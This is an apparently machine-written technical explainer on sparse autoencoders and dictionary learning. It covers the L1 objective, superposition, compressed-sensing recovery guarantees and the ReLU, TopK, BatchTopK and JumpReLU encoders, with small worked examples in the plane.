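# Sparse Dictionary Bottlenecks in Autoencoders

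## What a sparse dictionary bottleneck is

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its first half, the encoder, turns an input x (a list of n numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image) into another list of numbers, the code z. Its second half, the decoder, turns z back into an approximation of x. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared distance between the input and its approximation, averaged over many examples. The data need no labels, since each input is its own target.

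An autoencoder with a large enough code can reconstruct x by simply copying it, in which case the code reveals nothing about the data. Designers therefore restrict the code, and this restriction is the bottleneck. With a sparse dictionary bottleneck, the decoder can use only a few of its many vectors for each input. Neuroscientists, signal-processing engineers and, more recently, language model researchers have adopted this method. The language model researchers use it mainly because they hope each vector will stand for one thing a person can name, such as text in Arabic.

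### Narrow and sparse bottlenecks

The simplest restriction is a narrow code, with far fewer coordinates than the input. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) liken it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions along which they vary most. A sparse code can have more coordinates than the input, but only a few can be nonzero at once, and which ones are nonzero depends on the input.

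With a linear decoder, a narrow code of 20 coordinates can only produce points in a single 20-dimensional subspace of the input space, the same one for every input. A sparse code with 1,000 coordinates, 20 of them nonzero, also describes each input with 20 coefficients, but the 20 decoder vectors they multiply can change from input to input, and there are more than 10^41 possible sets. This suits data in which each example is simple but the collection as a whole is varied.

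In *Image Compression*, Watkins, Iaroshenko and colleagues (2017) compared a narrow autoencoder with a sparse model on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The autoencoder's middle layer was half the size of the input. The sparse model had about 42.6 times as many coordinates as the input, of which 1.37% were active on average. On peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better, the autoencoder scored 29.1. The sparse model scored 30.1 when it worked from a checkerboard of half the pixels, but only 26.4 when the missing half was random. These scores are weak evidence of how compact the sparse code is, because the sparse method stores half the pixels and computes the code only at decompression, to fill in the rest. It also needed much more computation than the autoencoder.

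### The dictionary and the objective

In a sparse dictionary bottleneck the decoder is a weighted sum. Each vector it can add is an atom, and the matrix D that holds the m atoms as its columns is the dictionary. The approximation of the input is

Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where dᵢ is the i-th atom and zᵢ its coefficient. (Many decoders also add a constant offset.) The dictionary is overcomplete if it has more atoms than the input has dimensions, that is, if m is greater than n. The active count, written L0, is the number of nonzero coefficients in z.

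The basic objective is to make this quantity small:

‖x − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, and the constant λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a sparser code. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that penalising the active count itself would give gradient descent no signal, because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The L1 penalty has a usable slope and still drives many coefficients to exactly zero. However, doubling the length of an atom and halving its coefficient cuts the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually prevent this by holding every atom to length one.

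A small example shows what the penalty is for. Take the plane, so that n = 2, and three atoms of length one at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.71, 0.71), d₃ = (0, 1).

Three atoms in two dimensions make an overcomplete dictionary. The code (1, 0, 1) rebuilds the point x = (1, 1) exactly by adding the horizontal and vertical atoms. The code (0, 1.41, 0) also rebuilds it exactly, using the diagonal atom alone, and (0.5, 0.71, 0.5) does so using all three. In fact, (1 − t, 1.41t, 1 − t) works for every number t, so infinitely many codes have zero reconstruction error, and that error can't be used to choose between them. The three codes listed first have 2, 1 and 3 active atoms, and their absolute values sum to 2, 1.41 and 1.71, so minimizing the L1 penalty selects the sparsest code in this example.

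Most points need more than one atom. The point (2, 1) has three exact codes with two active atoms each: (2, 0, 1), (1, 1.41, 0) and (0, 2.83, −1). Counting active atoms doesn't distinguish them, but the L1 penalty favours the second code, which uses the two atoms nearest to the point in angle. As well as removing some coefficients, the penalty shrinks the ones it keeps, because it increases with the size of each active coefficient. With λ = 0.2, the best code for (1, 1) is (0, 1.31, 0), which reconstructs the point as about (0.93, 0.93).

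The sparsest code can also be wrong. If some process made the point (1, 1) by switching on the horizontal and vertical atoms together, the code (0, 1.41, 0) wrongly attributes the point to the diagonal atom. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by assigning red, green and blue to three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so a dark red (one third red only) falls on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). Allowing at most two of the three colours makes every code unique, but salmon and white then have no code because they contain all three. Sparsity is therefore an assumption about how the data arose, and it resolves the ambiguity correctly only where that assumption holds. The theory of compressed sensing gives conditions under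 which an algorithm will find the sparse code that generated a point.

### From sparse codes to nameable atoms

The objective has no term that rewards atoms for matching concepts, meaning properties of the input that a person can name. The case for expecting them to match anyway starts from a weakness of narrow codes. With a linear decoder, one can rotate the coordinates of a narrow code, apply the opposite rotation to the decoder, and get the same reconstructions. No single coordinate is special, so there is little reason to expect one to match a concept. An L1 penalty removes this freedom because it depends on the choice of axes. For example, the code (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41.

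This does not explain why the favoured axes should be meaningful. Peng and colleagues give the usual answer, which is that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. If so, a code with one coordinate per concept would be sparse, and a search for sparse codes might find it. This argument makes such a code a good candidate but does not show that it is the sparsest one available.

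The approach goes back to a 1996 model of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field treated an image patch as a weighted sum of atoms, which they called basis functions, and conjectured that a few atoms from a large set would be enough to represent any given image. Their cost function had the form given above, squared error plus a penalty on spread-out coefficients. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, with similar results. For each patch, they solved for the best coefficients and then adjusted the atoms slightly to reduce the remaining error. They repeated this for about 400,000 patches from ten photographs of the American northwest.

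Most of the learned atoms were small, oriented patterns of light and dark at a particular place and scale, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal components of similar patches instead spread across the whole patch. The sparse model's reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance, so its explained variance was 0.9. When Olshausen and Field composed artificial images from known sparse parts, the procedure recovered those parts.

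Later work that cites this result tends to omit two details. First, the main experiment used 192 atoms for patches of 256 pixels, too few for an overcomplete dictionary. The method allowed overcomplete dictionaries, and a longer paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), studied them. Second, Olshausen and Field wanted to explain cells in the cortex through an efficient, statistically independent code. It was a welcome by-product that people could recognize the atoms as edges, which are among the simplest concepts.

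### Superposition

Recent interest in sparse dictionaries arose because individual neurons in a neural network are often hard to interpret. At each layer, a network represents its current input as a vector of numbers, the activation, with one entry per neuron. Researchers hoped to read these entries one at a time, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied a possible explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

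The explanation rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of activations and that an activation is approximately the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. This is the formula for Dz again, with concept directions as atoms. (Much of the literature says "feature" for the coefficient, the direction and the concept alike, which makes it easy to assume that the three always match.)

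At most n directions can be mutually perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If a network uses these extra directions to store concepts, the concepts interfere with each other. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores three concepts along atoms at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The first neuron responds to both the first and second concepts, so it is polysemantic. When only the first concept is present, reading along the second direction gives 0.71 instead of zero.

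Sparsity makes it tolerable to store more concepts than there are dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, where two on-or-off concepts are stored in a single number as the first minus the second. A positive value signals the first concept and a negative value the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel. If each is present independently 5% of the time, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers each concept with an explained variance of about 0.95. The best linear decoder reaches only 0.5, however rare the concepts are.

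Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements on its own. They trained a small network to pass five concepts of differing importance through two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon.

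If large networks do the same, then the concepts in an activation are a sparse code over an unknown overcomplete dictionary, and learning that dictionary should recover them. The evidence for this is suggestive but not settled. Shi and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because two concepts on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons make both neurons respond to both concepts without any crowding. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary learning can find interpretable atoms even without superposition, so its successes do not prove the hypothesis either. They regard the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that no single direction, and therefore no single atom, can capture.

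### Three uses of the same idea

The same objective serves three purposes, and a nameable atom is evidence of something different in each.

One can fit a sparse code to raw data, as Olshausen and Field did with photographs. The atoms are then in the same space as the data, so an atom learned from image patches is itself an image patch that anyone can look at. It shows a regularity in the data.

One can also build a sparse layer into a network and train the network with the layer in place. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) inserts such layers into existing models and continues training them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), with an added term for reconstruction error. Each layer compares the activation with a set of vectors, picks the k most similar, and passes on their unweighted sum. Later layers receive only this sum, so the sparsity applies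 to the network's own computation. Restricting a 410-million-parameter model to k = 8 at its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) reduced its next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the same as a 160-million-parameter model without the restriction.

In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues trained small networks on number sequences from a machine with 100 known states. Individual vectors identified states with 97.1% precision, against 70.5% for the best matching neurons. Swapping one state's vector for another's in several layers made the network predict as if it were in the other state. However, the network they analysed, with k = 1 throughout, produced valid moves only 64% of the time, against 97% for the unrestricted network. Versions with larger k recovered most of the lost performance.

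In the third use, researchers record a trained model's activations at one layer and fit a separate autoencoder to them while the model stays frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes. In current work on language models, "sparse autoencoder", or SAE, usually means this arrangement, in which the encoder predicts a sparse code in one pass and the decoder is the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that the method needs only unlabelled activations and orders of magnitude less computation than training the original model.

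Freezing the model preserves its performance, but sparsity is then imposed only on the SAE's description of the activations, which doesn't make the model itself easier to describe. Elhage and colleagues foresaw this trade-off, as well as the difficulty of not knowing in advance how many atoms to look for. The model can still use any part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, even though that part is missing from the dictionary.

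An SAE's atoms are directions in activation space, so no one can look at them directly. Peng and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to collect the inputs that give an atom a large coefficient and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Early SAEs on a one-layer model yielded labels such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers". Such a label describes when the atom is active. Shi and colleagues stress that whether the model uses that direction is a separate question. Testing this requires changing the activation along the atom and observing what the model does.

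## Recovering a sparse code from a known dictionary

In the three-atom example, infinitely many codes rebuilt the same point, and the sparsest of them was sometimes the wrong one. Compressed sensing is a branch of mathematics that gives conditions under which an algorithm can recover a sparse code z from a point x = Dz when the dictionary D is known. Autoencoders usually have to learn D as well, which is harder, so these results describe something close to the best case for an autoencoder.

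The field grew out of the problem of recovering m numbers from only n measurements, with n much smaller than m. Each measurement is a weighted sum of all m numbers, and ordinarily n equations can't determine m unknowns. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a small number of random measurements is enough to reconstruct the numbers very accurately if only a few of them are large. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, gives the example of a mobile phone network with few antennas and many users, of whom only a handful are on a call at any moment.

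The same equation describes an overcomplete dictionary. The m unknown numbers are the code, the weights are the entries of D, and the n coordinates of the input are the measurements. But the engineer can often choose the weights, whereas nobody chooses the directions in which a language model stores its concepts.

### The sparsest code

In its simplest form, the problem is to find the code z with the fewest nonzero coefficients that satisfies Dz = x exactly. If every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent, x has at most one code with k or fewer active atoms. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a nontrivial combination of at most 2k atoms that sums to zero, which contradicts linear independence.

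Kutyniok states this condition using the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. The condition is that k must be less than half the spark. The three atoms in the plane have a spark of 3, so only codes with one active atom are certain to be unique. The spark can't exceed n + 1, and atoms drawn at random from a continuous distribution reach that maximum with probability one.

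By this standard, sparse codes can be unique even with surprisingly many active atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on the 2,304-dimensional activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. If the atoms were random, any exact code with up to 1,152 active atoms would be the only one that sparse. The active counts they tested included 160, well below this limit.

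Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Trying every set of atoms is infeasible at this size because there are about 10^494 ways to choose 160 atoms from 73,728. Uniqueness of this kind also holds only for exact codes, and a small error in x can make a completely different set of atoms fit almost as well.

### L1 minimization and orthogonal matching pursuit

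The first practical method is L1 minimization, known in signal processing as basis pursuit. It picks the code with the smallest L1 penalty among those that satisfy Dz = x. The penalty is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum. Standard software can solve the problem as a linear program.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the code one atom at a time:

1. Start with no atoms, so that the residual (the part of x still unexplained) is x itself.
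2. Take the inner product of the residual with every unit-length atom, and select the atom for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the atoms selected so far by least squares.
4. Subtract the new reconstruction from x to get the new residual. Stop if it is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

The refitting in step 3 leaves the residual perpendicular to every selected atom, so OMP never selects the same atom twice.

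OMP and L1 minimization can return different codes for the same point. For example, the point (3, 1) has inner products of 3, 2.83 and 1 with atoms at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, so OMP selects the horizontal atom first. This leaves a residual of (0, 1), which the vertical atom explains completely. The final code is (3, 0, 1), whose absolute values sum to 4. L1 minimization instead returns (2, 1.41, 0), whose absolute values sum to 3.41. Both codes reconstruct the point exactly with two active atoms, so whichever code generated the point, one of the methods fails to recover it.

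On larger problems, *Beyond Nyquist* (2009) reports that greedy methods such as OMP work well when the code is extremely sparse, and that L1 minimization is usually more powerful otherwise. Greedy methods need less computation, which makes them attractive for large dictionaries. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes matching pursuit as a possible replacement for an SAE's encoder.

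### Coherence

Both methods can go wrong because atoms overlap. The inner product of x with one atom includes a contribution from every other active atom, and an inactive atom can collect enough of these to look active. The coherence of a dictionary, written μ, limits the size of each contribution. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms: 0 if all the atoms are perpendicular, and 1 if two of them lie along the same line. Kutyniok's survey gives the classic guarantee. If x has an exact code with k active atoms and

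k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other code is as sparse, and both L1 minimization and OMP will find it.

The proof for OMP compares the inner products of x with active and inactive atoms. Let a be the largest absolute coefficient in the code. The inner product of x with the corresponding atom has size at least a(1 − (k − 1)μ), because that atom contributes a and each of the other k − 1 active atoms can reduce the total by at most μa. For an inactive atom, the size is at most kμa, because each of the k active atoms contributes at most μa. OMP therefore selects an active atom whenever kμ < 1 − (k − 1)μ, which rearranges to the condition above. The new residual is again a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies at every step.

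The three atoms in the plane have a coherence of 0.71, which puts the limit at 1.21 and so covers only codes with one active atom. Larger dictionaries do better, but the Welch bound restricts how much better. For m atoms in n dimensions,

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1))).

With 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.0205. The guarantee then covers at most 24 active atoms, far fewer than the 160 in the Gemma SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on synthetic data, with 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active. The lowest possible coherence there is about 0.098, so the guarantee covers at most 5 active atoms.

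These are upper limits for a perfectly spaced dictionary. Random atoms are less evenly spread. At the first size, the closest pair among so many would have an inner product of roughly 0.13, and the guarantee would cover four active atoms. At the second, the inner product would be roughly 0.5, and the guarantee would cover one.

When a dictionary has many more atoms than dimensions, the Welch bound is close to 1/√n, so the guarantee can't cover much more than √n/2 active atoms. Doubling that number takes four times as many dimensions. *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2012) calls this limit the "square-root bottleneck" and shows that OMP can exceed it, with high probability, if each atom's inner products with the others also average close to zero.

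The guarantee is restrictive because it must hold for every sparse code, including the rare ones in which all the interference adds up in the same direction. Typical codes are easier to recover. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example with 50 evenly spaced atoms in 25 dimensions, where the coherence is 1/7 and the guarantee covers three active atoms. They take a code with six active atoms, compute the inner product of x with each atom in the dictionary, and identify all six with a single threshold.

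They also prove a result for codes whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. If each atom is active independently at random, this one-step method succeeds with high probability for up to on the order of n/log m active atoms, compared with √n in the worst case. This limit grows faster, but its constants are poor. At the size of the Gemma SAE, even with the lowest possible coherence, their formula guarantees a 90% chance of success only up to an average of about 12 active atoms, fewer than the 24 above.

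### Restricted isometry and random dictionaries

Coherence compares atoms two at a time. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a condition on larger groups. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order k if, for some constant δ between 0 and 1,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k nonzero coefficients. Any k atoms then behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors, even though the whole set can't.

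The property is most useful at order 2k. The difference between two codes with k active atoms has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, so the inequality on the left ensures that the distance between the corresponding points is at least a constant multiple of the distance between the codes. A small error in x therefore can't make two very different sparse codes look alike, which the spark doesn't guarantee. According to Kutyniok, L1 minimization recovers every code with k active atoms if δ at order 2k is below 0.473. She also gives a version for codes that are only approximately sparse, with a few large coefficients and many small ones, where the error is at most a constant times the sum of the small coefficients' absolute values, divided by √k.

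Unfortunately, checking whether a given dictionary has this property is computationally intractable in general. Theorists avoid the difficulty by drawing the dictionary at random. If the entries of D are independent Gaussian numbers, suitably scaled, the property holds with high probability once

n ≥ C k ln(m/k)

for some constant C. The logarithm reflects the number of possible sets of active atoms: the natural logarithm of the number of ways to choose k atoms from m is roughly k ln(m/k) + k when k is much smaller than m. Multiplying the number of atoms by ten therefore adds only about 2.3Ck to the required dimensions. Kutyniok notes that no choice of measurements can improve on this growth rate, and that the best known non-random constructions need n to grow almost as fast as k².

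For the Gemma SAE, k ln(m/k) is about 981, well below the 2,304 dimensions available. For the synthetic data it is about 101, just above the 100 available. But the theorem doesn't specify the constant C, so the figure of 981 shows only that the Gemma SAE is in the right order of magnitude. This is easy to miss because work on SAEs sometimes states the condition without C, as O'Neill and colleagues do.

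Other results give constants that differ widely. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) quotes a requirement of 2k ln(m/k) + 1.25k dimensions for L1 minimization with random measurements. *Compressed Sensing with Prior Information* (2014) derives almost the same formula for recovering a given sparse code with high probability from Gaussian measurements. Rudelson proves in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* that 11.7k(1.5 + ln(m/k)) dimensions are enough for one Gaussian dictionary to work on all sparse codes at once.

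| Dimensions required | Gemma SAE: 160 of 73,728 atoms active, 2,304 dimensions available | Synthetic data: 20 of 3,200 atoms active, 100 dimensions available |
|---|---|---|
| k ln(m/k), with the constant left out | 981 | 101 |
| A given code, formula in *Simple Bounds* | 2,163 | 228 |
| Every code at once, formula from Rudelson | 14,300 | 1,540 |

In the middle row, the Gemma SAE just passes, while the synthetic data miss by more than a factor of two. The synthetic data have 20 active atoms per 100 dimensions, compared with about 7 for the Gemma SAE, although both dictionaries have 32 atoms per dimension. An SAE that fails on the synthetic data could therefore do better on a real model if the real model's atoms were random.

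All of these thresholds are sufficient conditions, and some are very conservative, so recovery can still succeed when one isn't met. Candes and Tao used L1 minimization to correct errors in transmitted messages, where the sparse code is the list of errors. With twice as many coefficients as dimensions, their theorem covered codes in which at most 0.023% of the coefficients were nonzero. In their simulations the method worked up to about 17%, and they called their bounds "overly pessimistic".

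### Applying the theory to network activations

If a network stores concepts in superposition, its activations have the form Dz. These guarantees don't apply directly, most obviously because they assume D is known, and nobody knows it. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls the assumption of a known projection unrealistic and turns to methods that learn the dictionary together with the codes, which need their own conditions.

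The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues shows how much this can matter. In its simplest version, the data otherwise suited the theory. The atoms were random, and each was active independently with the same probability. Each SAE also had the correct number of atoms and the correct target for the active count. Three of the four types of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true atoms, and one of these closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, found 99.9%. So the atoms were learnable, even at a size where the formula for L1 minimization gives no guarantee, but a fairly good reconstruction did not show that an SAE had learned them. Shi and colleagues make the same point about real models, where an SAE can return a reconstruction even if the concepts violate the theory's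 assumptions.

A trained network's directions are also unlikely to resemble random draws. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that arranged their concepts in opposite pairs and pentagons. Two opposite directions have a coherence of 1, so the coherence theory guarantees nothing, yet the network can separate them because its coefficients are never negative. The theory is too pessimistic here because it allows for negative coefficients. In other cases, the lack of a guarantee would be justified. If two concepts in a large dictionary had directions with an inner product of 0.9, the guarantee would shrink to one active atom for the whole dictionary, however well spaced the others were. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) treats a network layer as a compressed-sensing measurement and concludes that some error in the recovered concepts is irreducible when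 the conditions don't fully hold.

Finally, related concepts tend to occur together, as judges, statutes and appeals do in a passage about a court case. Guarantees that hold for every sparse code still apply, but they are weak, allowing only 24 active atoms or requiring 14,300 dimensions. The results that allow more active atoms or require fewer dimensions describe typical codes, in which the choice of active atoms is independent of the angles between them. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the atoms that are active together will tend to be the ones that overlap most. The codes that arise in practice would then be among the hardest to recover, and results about typical codes would not apply to them.

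### When an autoencoder recovers the code

L1 minimization and OMP both do a fresh computation for each input. An autoencoder has a fixed encoder, so it needs a separate analysis. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, asked when a single encoding step can recover the code that generated an input. They assumed that the coefficients are independent, bounded and never negative, and that each is zero most of the time. For a coefficient zᵢ with atom dᵢ, their encoder computes

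max(0, dᵢ · (x − mean of x) + mean of zᵢ).

To estimate each coefficient, the encoder subtracts the average input, takes the inner product with the corresponding atom, adds back the coefficient's average value, and sets negative results to zero. Subtracting the average input removes the average interference from the other atoms, leaving only its fluctuations. Arpit and colleagues bounded the probability of a large error and found that the bound is strongest when the atoms have length one and low coherence, and that it improves as the code becomes sparser.

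They tested this on 5,000 synthetic codes with 200 coefficients, each active 2% of the time, and 180-dimensional inputs. They counted a coefficient as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1, and gave zero and nonzero coefficients equal total weight. The error was 0.21% with a low-coherence dictionary and 45.75% with a dictionary of all-positive entries, whose atoms overlap heavily. In another experiment, they withheld the dictionary and trained an autoencoder on 50,000 inputs. The autoencoder recovered almost all the atoms, and the error in the codes was 1.61%.

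These results show that a simple encoder can work, but the test was easy. The dictionary was barely overcomplete, with 200 atoms in 180 dimensions, and only four atoms were active on average. The random interference in each inner product was therefore only about 0.03, while the active coefficients averaged 0.5.

The Gemma SAE is a much harder case. If its atoms were random and 160 of them were active, each with a coefficient of 1, the interference in each inner product would have a standard deviation of about 0.26. A threshold of 0.5 would keep nearly all the active atoms but also about 2,100 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 1 would exclude almost all of the inactive atoms but also half the active ones.

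OMP works better in this situation. The largest inner product very probably belongs to an active atom, and once OMP has subtracted that atom, the remaining inner products contain less interference. A one-step encoder can't make such corrections. O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code, even where compressed sensing guarantees that recovery is possible.

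## Encoders that compute the code in one pass

A standard SAE encoder multiplies the input by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. These operations are also the first step of a classical algorithm that, given enough steps, minimizes the L1 objective for that input. The algorithm's later steps correct errors from the first, but a standard SAE encoder omits them.

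### Iterative soft thresholding

The algorithm is ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, and it works with a fixed dictionary. If coefficients can't be negative, as in most SAEs, one step is

z ← max(0, z + sDᵀ(x − Dz) − sλ/2).

Here Dᵀ(x − Dz) contains the inner products of the residual with the atoms, so adding it increases the coefficients of atoms that point along the residual. The step size is s, and λ is still the weight of the L1 penalty. Subtracting sλ/2 from every coefficient accounts for the penalty, and the maximum sets negative results to zero. If s is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, no step increases the objective. A variant called FISTA adds momentum and needs fewer steps.

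ISTA usually starts from a code of all zeros, as Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. The residual is then x itself, and the first step reduces to

z = max(0, Wx + b), with W = sDᵀ and every entry of b equal to −sλ/2.

This is the standard SAE encoder with tied weights, meaning that the rows of the encoder matrix are the atoms. Many SAEs instead train W and b separately from the dictionary.

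A one-pass encoder can activate atoms that don't belong in the code, as the three atoms at 0, 45 and 90 degrees show. If the input is the 45-degree atom, the correct code is (0, 1, 0). The input's inner products with the atoms are 0.71, 1 and 0.71, so an encoder with W = Dᵀ and a threshold of 0.5 returns (0.21, 0.50, 0.21). All three atoms are active because the outer two overlap with the 45-degree atom.

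ISTA eventually removes the outer atoms from the code. With s = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the first step gives (0.30, 0.45, 0.30). Each later step moves a little weight from the outer atoms to the diagonal one, until the outer coefficients reach zero at step 43. The code then settles at (0, 0.9, 0), where the penalty keeps the diagonal coefficient slightly too small. Almost all the steps go into finding the right atoms, and the reconstruction barely changes while they do. Its length is 88% of the input's from the first step through step 42 and ends at 90%, so someone who watched only the reconstruction error would have stopped after one step.

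### Unrolled encoders

A compromise is to keep a fixed number of steps and make each one a layer of a network. Multiplying out the ISTA step gives

z ← max(0, Wx + Sz − θ), with S = I − sDᵀD and θ = sλ/2.

The entry of S that links two different atoms is −s times their inner product. An active atom therefore lowers the coefficients of atoms that overlap with it, which can't happen in a single pass. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed learning W, S and θ from data so that a few layers could replace many ISTA steps. Their network is known as LISTA, for learned ISTA. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports that classical solvers usually slow down as they approach the answer, whereas later work showed that unrolled solvers can reduce the error by a constant factor per layer.

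LISTA assumes a given dictionary, and it scales badly because the size of S grows with the square of the number of atoms. For the Gemma SAE with 73,728 atoms, S would have about 5.4 billion entries, 16 times as many as the encoder and decoder matrices together. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) ties the matrices to the dictionary instead, and keeps at most k coefficients after each step. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) uses a LISTA-style network for a first guess and ISTA-style steps to refine it.

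### ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Most SAEs keep the single pass and differ in how they turn the values v = Wx + b into a sparse code.

A ReLU encoder sets zᵢ = max(0, vᵢ), and training adds an L1 penalty with weight λ. This weight controls the number of active atoms only indirectly, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to add a controller that adjusts λ during training to compare SAEs at equal counts in *SynthSAEBench* (2026). The penalty is also known to shrink correct coefficients. In the example, the threshold must be at least 0.71 to set the outer atoms' coefficients to zero, which leaves the diagonal atom with a coefficient of at most 0.29 instead of 1. O'Neill and colleagues list the gated SAE as one remedy, because it selects the active atoms separately from estimating their coefficients.

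A TopK encoder keeps the k largest entries of v and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active entries at k without a penalty, which removes that source of shrinkage. However, every input gets the same k, regardless of how many concepts it contains.

BatchTopK keeps the kB largest values across a batch of B inputs, so each input keeps k values on average rather than exactly k. During training, an input's code therefore depends on the other inputs in its batch. To remove this dependence after training, the SAE keeps every value above a fixed threshold estimated during training, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes.

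A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold θᵢ for each atom. It sets zᵢ = vᵢ if vᵢ is above θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise, so a coefficient that passes keeps its full size. Training penalizes the number of active atoms, again weighted by a constant λ. This count has no usable gradient, so training updates the thresholds using an approximate gradient that is nonzero near each threshold.

The table shows each method's output for the 45-degree atom d₂ and for the same atom at twice the strength, with W = Dᵀ. The correct codes are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 0). Ties between the outer atoms go to the horizontal one.

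| Encoder | Code for d₂ | Code for 2d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, threshold 0.5 | (0.21, 0.50, 0.21) | (0.91, 1.50, 0.91) |
| ReLU, threshold 0.8 | (0, 0.20, 0) | (0.61, 1.20, 0.61) |
| TopK, k = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (0.71, 1, 0) | (1.41, 2, 0) |
| BatchTopK, k = 1, both inputs in one batch | (0, 0, 0) | (1.41, 2, 0) |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.8 | (0, 1, 0) | (1.41, 2, 1.41) |
| Matching pursuit | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

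A threshold that works for the weaker input fails on the stronger one, because the overlap grows with the input's strength. TopK encodes both inputs correctly, but only if k is correct. BatchTopK assigns both places to the stronger input and leaves the weaker one with no code. Training W can reduce these errors, since its rows need not equal the atoms. After training, BatchTopK is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all atoms, which is consistent with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's remark that the two perform almost equally well on language models.

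### The geometry each encoder assumes

Each atom is active only in a region of the input space called its receptive field. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the nonlinearity determines the shape of this region, and therefore which concepts an atom can match.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, an atom is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the diagonal atom with a threshold of 0.8 is active for every point beyond a line perpendicular to it, including (2, 0), which lies along the horizontal atom. These encoders therefore suit a concept that a flat boundary can separate from everything else. With TopK and k = 1, the diagonal atom is active for any point at an angle between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, at any distance from the origin. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in direction. It is also based on the assumption that every concept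 needs the same number of atoms, although researchers have found some concepts, such as the days of the week, that occupy two dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters near the origin and others further out, so that a straight line could cut off the outer ones but not the inner ones. They scored each atom by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on an outer cluster but never above 0.5 on an inner one. TopK atoms did fairly poorly on both.

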